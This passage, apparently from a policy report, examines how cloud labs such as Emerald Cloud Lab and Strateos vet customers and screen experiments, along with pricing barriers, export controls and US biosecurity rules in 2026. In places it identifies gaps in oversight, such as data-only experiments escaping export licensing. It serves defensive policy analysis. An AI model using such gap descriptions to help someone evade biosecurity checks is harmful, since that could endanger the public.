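There is also some evidence that labs ask for more than ECL's terms require. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, found that users of cloud labs generally have to give personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment information. ECL's terms do not mention an affiliation, and it was unclear to Brockmann and her colleagues how far a lab could verify one. They also reported that at least some providers, which they did not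 name, had begun screening the types of experiment customers request.

ECL may vet its customers even though it has no public statement about doing so. A company might reasonably keep its checks private, because a detailed description would help people evade them. But without a public statement, outsiders can't tell how careful any vetting is.

### ECL's Security Center

Emerald Cloud Lab's *Security Center* covers data and operational security rather than who may use the lab. It invites visitors to "start your security review" and to view or request documents, including a security technical note and policies on access control, asset management and data management. The company also says it has a plan for continuing to operate after a disaster.

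A drug company's IT department would want these documents before trusting another firm with unpublished results. The page does not mention how ECL vets its customers. The access control policy probably explains who can log in to ECL's systems and how ECL removes their access. That could help prevent misuse by an intruder, but such a policy would not usually cover whether a paying customer has a legitimate purpose.

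Emerald Cloud Lab's *Legal* page, which collects the company's contracts, has no separate policy on biosecurity or customer screening either. It links to the terms of service, a privacy policy for Californians, and the agreements of Amazon and Wolfram, whose services ECL uses. Further restrictions may appear elsewhere, because the terms also bind customers to any limits in ECL's documentation and software. Those limits probably concern what an instrument or function can do, and so fall under experiment review.

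### Strateos

The clearest public rule on who can be a customer comes from Transcriptic, which became part of Strateos. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* (2019), scientists opened an account with a name, an email address, some information about their organisation and payment details. Transcriptic also refused to send samples to residential addresses or receive samples from them. This would have hindered someone working from a garage, at least until they rented a commercial address. It would have hindered a customer less if they used materials already at the lab and wanted only data back.

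Lee called Strateos's labs "AI Compatible" in an August 2020 presentation for a panel organised by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Strateos previewed the event in a blog post, *The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) Innovations Dialogue*, under the heading "Biosecurity is Vital in the Cloud Laboratory". The company said it had contributed to several publications on the subject and had worked with the National Defense University, part of the US Department of Defense, to evaluate the vulnerabilities of cloud-lab tools and the potential for misuse.

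This suggests that Strateos took the subject seriously, since a company that wanted to avoid questions about misuse would be unlikely to volunteer for a disarmament panel. But the post describes no procedure for vetting customers or reviewing experiments. One of Lee's slides is headed "Security" but apparently has no text beneath it, though Lee may well have described the company's procedures aloud. UNIDIR's account of the event, *Life Sciences, International Security and Disarmament* (Anand, 2020), describes privacy as a feature of cloud labs and warns that once a scientist has access, the provider "may not necessarily know what experiments are being run".

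That warning applies to some of Strateos's work more than the rest. The company told Ireland that customers could start a ready-made workflow within weeks but would need to work with its scientists on a complex, bespoke programme. The staff who review protocols for its hosted service would also learn a good deal about an experiment, but Strateos presents that review as scientific help and does not say that it covers misuse.

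A legitimate customer might also lack the usual signs of being one. Marc Siladi, Strateos's executive director of commercial operations, told Ireland that some new customers were large companies from outside science, "not traditional life science organisations". A lab that asked only for a record of biological research would turn them away. To accept them, it would need another way to judge what they wanted.

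Since Strateos moved towards clients' own sites in 2023, it may seldom have had to make that judgement. A drug company with a private cloud lab already knows the employees who use it, and it probably has safety staff who can ask what they are doing. Outsiders whom the client invites in are a harder case. When Eli Lilly began working with Transcriptic, one of Lilly's vice presidents said the technology would enhance its partnerships with "external innovators", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lilly would presumably vet those partners, because it chooses them and owns the research programme. Strateos might have no contact with them, and it does not seem to have said publicly whether its contracts require clients to vet outside users or review their experiments.

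### Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon University planned to open its lab first to its own staff and students, and later to outsiders, including high-school students, researchers from smaller universities and start-ups. The high-school students and researchers would have an institution to vouch for them, but a start-up might have nobody. Doerge and Blackburn did not discuss in their interview with MacDonald how the lab would decide which outsiders to accept.

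On a fundraising page from before the lab opened, Carnegie Mellon University said that training would lead to "official Cloud Lab certification", after which people could begin independent research. It also asked donors to pay for classes and student projects, where a teacher would presumably supervise the work. The certificate mainly controls access. It should show that someone can use the lab competently, but the page does not say whether the training covers biosafety or whether anyone asks trainees about their research.

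It is unclear whether CMU has published biosafety rules specific to the cloud lab or conditions for outside users. American universities commonly have committees that review work with hazardous biological material, and CMU's general rules would presumably apply to its own researchers wherever they worked. A start-up that rents time in the lab may have no such committee, and its staff do not answer to the university. As the lab's owner, CMU would be the natural choice to vet the start-up, while ECL's technicians, who were to run the lab at first, would be closest to its experiments. Neither organisation seems to have said publicly who would vet outside users or monitor their experiments.

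## Whether these assurances answer the concern about misuse

The concern is that someone could use a cloud lab to help develop a biological or chemical weapon without owning the equipment or having all the bench skills. Brockmann and colleagues think a cloud lab could help with development and testing, but consider it highly unlikely that anyone could use one to produce a weapon on a military scale without being detected. Anyone who tried would still have to turn a laboratory result into a usable weapon somewhere else.

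The argument that misuse is unlikely has four premises: providers know their customers, they can see what those customers run, their facilities limit what customers can do, and cost and setup effort keep casual users out. The companies have been clearest about their ability to see what is run, both in their 2022 assurances to the press and in Kleinbaum's 2023 remarks about continuous checks. ECL's contract supports the premise about facilities by excluding anything above BSL-2. The claim that providers know their customers reached the public second-hand, through Filippa Lentzos's remark about "trusted partners". The argument about cost and effort comes from outside observers and fits poorly with advertising that promises wide access.

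### Knowing the customer

The fullest case for this premise comes from the 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users work on catastrophic risks. Responding to a podcast guest who had estimated that there were dozens of cloud labs, maybe a hundred, the author counts only a handful of commercial services, chiefly ECL, Strateos and Ginkgo, and believes that ECL and Ginkgo each have few customers. The author argues that anyone who wanted to make a pathogen at one of these labs would face awkward conversations with staff about the protocol and its purpose.

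RAND, an American research organisation, counted more labs. An April 2025 paper listed on its *Terrorism Risk Management* page describes 15 cloud labs around the world and discusses how they could help bad actors develop chemical or biological weapons. The forum author replies that most of the 15 appear to be internal platforms that an outside scientist could not use. If so, the two counts are compatible, because RAND included labs that do not sell access to the public.

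Two RAND researchers had already argued, in a November 2024 commentary that Brockmann and colleagues cite, that cloud labs should standardise robust biosecurity measures. If only some labs screen experiments, a customer whom one lab turns away can try another, even if there are only a handful of providers. The forum author accepts this and recommends customer vetting and screening of both DNA and protocols, under national and ideally global rules, so that customers can't evade the checks just by switching suppliers. The author therefore seems to agree with the RAND researchers on the remedy, but considers the problem less urgent, ranking cloud labs well below other biological risks.

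The post predicts what providers would ask but does not describe any provider's procedure. Staff who help a customer set up an experiment need to know whether their instruments suit the job, and a plausible cover story would satisfy them. Brockmann and colleagues think it is inherently difficult to tell a legitimate series of experiments from a concealed weapons programme, because there are few warning signs when the materials are not on a control list. They expect asking for an address and an affiliation to hinder a small group more than a state, which could work through a real university.

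Even if ECL knows the organisation that pays it, it may not know which of that organisation's employees is using the lab on a given night, or why.

The forum author worries more about CROs than cloud labs for small-scale bespoke work, because CRO staff can do things that robots can't. But a CRO's client has to explain the work to the people who will carry it out. The author also recognises this difference, and suggests treating cloud labs as CROs with less human oversight.

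### Seeing what is run

In July 2019 the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons, discussed cloud labs at a closed meeting in Paris. Lentzos co-wrote an article about the meeting for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article said that cloud labs give customers more privacy than CROs do, because a cloud lab "does not necessarily know what experiments are being run". Some research can serve either medicine or harm, and the article argued that providers would need to know what was happening in their machines to judge the intentions behind it.

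That description of the industry is from 2019 and based largely on Transcriptic, and it is not evidence of what ECL does in 2026. But Kleinbaum said in 2023 that ECL's team did not know what its clients were working on, so clients still had some of that privacy, alongside checks.

Because ECL has a contractual right to inspect experiments, a customer cannot refuse inspection on grounds of confidentiality. The right may also deter some people if they believe ECL uses it. But to stop a harmful experiment, a person or a program has to check the protocol before it runs, recognise the problem and be able to halt the work. A lab that never uses its right to inspect is in much the same position as the provider described in 2019.

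Cloud labs have an advantage over ordinary labs because their customers already write protocols in a form that software can read. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype built at a hackathon in April 2026. The program converts protocols from several formats, including ECL's, into a common one, maps how the steps connect and looks for combinations that should trigger a biosafety or biosecurity review. Gault built it because a reviewer who sees only single steps or reagents can miss what the whole experiment does. The prototype is far from a dependable screen, but it suggests that protocol format is not the main obstacle to screening.

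Even a complete protocol may reveal little about its purpose. A scientist measuring a protein's stability might be designing a medicine, an industrial enzyme or something harmful, and the instructions to the instruments could be identical in each case. Software can flag known hazards in a protocol, but someone would have to ask the customer what the work is for.

Brockmann and colleagues point out that an automated lab's log of every action could also serve as evidence if someone breaks export law. But in many countries prosecutors would still have to prove intent, which is difficult when the only human contribution was the original code.

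### What the facilities allow

ECL's BSL-2 limit keeps the most dangerous pathogens out of its building, which rules out a good deal of harmful work. But biosafety levels exist to protect staff and the surrounding community from the material in the lab, so the limit doesn't stop data from leaving the building. The forum author is not worried about cloud labs overall but sees a real risk that people could use their data to make pathogens more dangerous.

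Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, makes a similar distinction in discussing AutoDNA, an automated lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and coordinate the instruments. Before anything runs, AutoDNA tests the instrument code in a simulation, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine. A harmful experiment with correct code would pass the same test. Turner quotes a commentary by James Zou, published alongside the AutoDNA paper: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Turner and Zou both argue for screening proposed experiments before they run, and Turner would add access controls and a record of who authorised the work.

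AutoDNA's demonstrations were harmless. The agents optimised DNA synthesis, stored a digital message in DNA and read it back by sequencing. People built the lab, prepared its reagents and fixed some equipment failures, and Turner notes that the study does not show that a novice could do dangerous work with it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, nevertheless agreed that the lab would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause an experiment.

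The same reasoning applies to an ordinary cloud lab. ECL's software can reject a spin speed that would wreck a centrifuge, and its staff can refuse a sample that might infect them. Neither check requires anyone to consider what the customer will do with the results.

Technical limits provide some protection against misuse. According to Brockmann and colleagues, cloud labs still can't perform some techniques, and their users need enough laboratory experience to define an experiment properly and anticipate how it might fail. Remote users also can't stand beside the instrument and notice when something looks wrong. These limits also frustrate legitimate customers, so the companies have a commercial reason to remove them.

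### Cost and setup effort

The published prices differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Date | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $25 for an average experiment at ECL | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| 2022 | About $24,000 a month for academics to run three experiments at a time at ECL, and over $1 million a year for the largest plan | Ireland |
| 2026 | Contracts at ECL starting above $250,000 a year | The forum post, which gives it as a reported figure |

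The 2022 academic price comes to $288,000 a year, which is consistent with the 2026 figure. The 2019 figure of $25 per experiment is harder to reconcile with either. A customer paying $24,000 a month would have to complete 960 experiments, or 32 a day, to bring the average down to $25. Only three can run at a time, so each could take little more than two hours. The 2019 figure may leave out the subscription, or ECL may have charged differently then.

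In 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited the $25 experiment as a worrying sign that cloud labs were opening biology to more people. The forum author cites the annual contract as a sign that few people can get in. The contract's higher price is more recent and is what a new customer has to commit to, so it is the better guide to who can use ECL in 2026. A curious amateur is very unlikely to spend that much.

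The price does not stop a government, a well-funded group, or someone whose employer or university already pays for an account. The industry does not present its prices as a barrier, either. An annual subscription often costs less than a single piece of laboratory equipment, according to a promotional article in R&D World. ECL and Strateos in theory let anyone with "a laptop and credit card" use a world-class facility, according to HumanProgress' *Cloud labs and remote research aren’t the future of science*. Carnegie Mellon promised to democratise science. If the labs fulfil such promises, price will become a weaker safeguard, so a lab that relies on it for security would need another safeguard in place before cutting its rates.

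Setup effort is a more complicated barrier. The forum author explains that each provider has its own software, and that customers must check a protocol against the available instruments and then refine it with the provider's staff. The programming is getting easier. Coscientist wrote working code for ECL in 2023 once it had the documentation, and AI models have improved greatly since then. Refining a protocol on real instruments is harder to automate.

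The difficulty of setting up an experiment also leads customers to talk with staff. If software made setup easy, the labs would lose a barrier to casual users and much of their opportunity to ask what the work is for.

### How export controls apply

States have mainly relied on export controls to stop the trade in materials and knowledge for chemical and biological weapons. In a May 2025 paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European think tanks, Brockmann and colleagues examined how these controls would apply at each stage of using a cloud lab. They focused on the Australia Group's control lists and the EU regulation that implements them.

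Export controls work best on physical goods. A customer who sends a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical precursor to a lab in another country may need a licence, and so may a lab that ships a listed product back. Unlisted items also need a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned, that they may be intended for a weapons programme.

Information is harder to control. The code that describes an experiment could in principle count as controlled technology, but Brockmann and colleagues think this unlikely. The results are more likely to count, but most would be early-stage research, which could be exempt as basic science. Customers usually use the lab's software through a website without receiving a copy, and countries disagree about whether that is an export. If the lab's staff help to design the experiment, their advice might count as technical assistance, which can also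 require a licence.

A customer who uses materials already at the lab and wants only data back may therefore never send or receive anything that clearly needs a licence. Brockmann and colleagues single out this case as especially hard for authorities to detect. When the customer and the lab are in the same country, there will often be no export.

Brockmann and colleagues recommend that governments write guidance for cloud labs and contact them directly, partly so that a lab could not later claim not to have known its obligations. In 2019, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the Australia Group as still weighing options that ranged from industry self-regulation to new export controls. Nearly six years later, Brockmann and colleagues were still advising the group's members to keep assessing the technology.

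### Legal duties in December 2026

No US rule in force in December 2026 seems to impose a general duty on cloud labs to vet their users or review their experiments. The clearest evidence is the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated on 16 November, which mentions cloud laboratories and states that the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which carries enforceable penalties but covers only certain dangerous agents and toxins. Oversight of other work relies on a mix of laws, guidance and self-governance that varies by type of experiment.

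Two policies from 2026 affect some of the work that a cloud lab might do. One is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, the policy applies to plans to create or modify a biological agent in ways that meet its definition of dangerous gain of function, including when the idea came from computer modelling. A customer planning such work could fall under the policy wherever the experiment took place. The briefing does not describe any duty on a lab to find out whether its customers are planning it.

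On 5 November the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA and RNA, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy these materials, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. Recipients can lose their funding over violations and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

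These rules will put a real check on purchases of DNA, an important ingredient, including purchases by university cloud labs that receive federal life-sciences money. They do not cover a privately funded company that buys DNA for its own project at ECL. It is also unclear whose legitimacy a supplier would check when a cloud lab orders DNA for a remote user. If the supplier checks only the lab, it could remain unaware of who the remote user is.

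The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend screening of DNA orders to every supplier and buyer. Bills in both chambers would partly do this, but neither had become law by mid-November. Even a universal rule would not cover experiments that use no synthetic DNA.

### Conditions on the federal cloud labs

The federal programme for programmable cloud laboratories comes closer to requiring vetting. Under NSF's July 2025 call for proposals, every lab in the network "must also implement measures to prevent inappropriate use", including procedures for secure access and for monitoring what users do. Applicants had to describe how they would vet users and proposed experiments. Experimental workflows must produce detailed reports for later audit.

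These are conditions of funding, so they bind the 20 teams that won awards, including the one behind Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry. They do not bind ECL's own business in Austin unless its lab is part of a funded project. The call sets no minimum standard for vetting, such as which documents to check or who should read a protocol. NSF may have added detail in its agreements with individual labs, but it does not normally publish winning proposals in full, so outsiders cannot easily compare the plans.

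The biosecurity condition also became outdated quickly. NSF told the labs to follow federal policies on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause pandemics. A May 2025 executive order had already required the White House to revise or replace the 2024 version of those rules, which led to the July 2026 policy. The labs presumably have to follow the new policy, although the call does not specify what happens when a policy changes.

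The programme also lists ease of access as an aim, directly after the requirement to prevent inappropriate use. NSF originally expected to make up to six awards, but the network has more than three times that many operators. When Penn State announced its award in July 2026, it emphasised that researchers would be able to use its lab from anywhere and did not mention vetting. That omission matters less than it would at a biology lab, because Penn State will be making thin films for semiconductors and quantum devices.

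New users will at least go through a selection process. Each lab has to hold recruitment workshops, review the candidates and train those it accepts. NSF wants people with interesting, suitable experiments, so the reviewers will have to learn what each applicant hopes to do, even if they are judging scientific merit more than the potential for harm. Under NSF's timetable, the labs should be ready for outside users two years after the awards begin, and the first users are supposed to be "friendly" ones.
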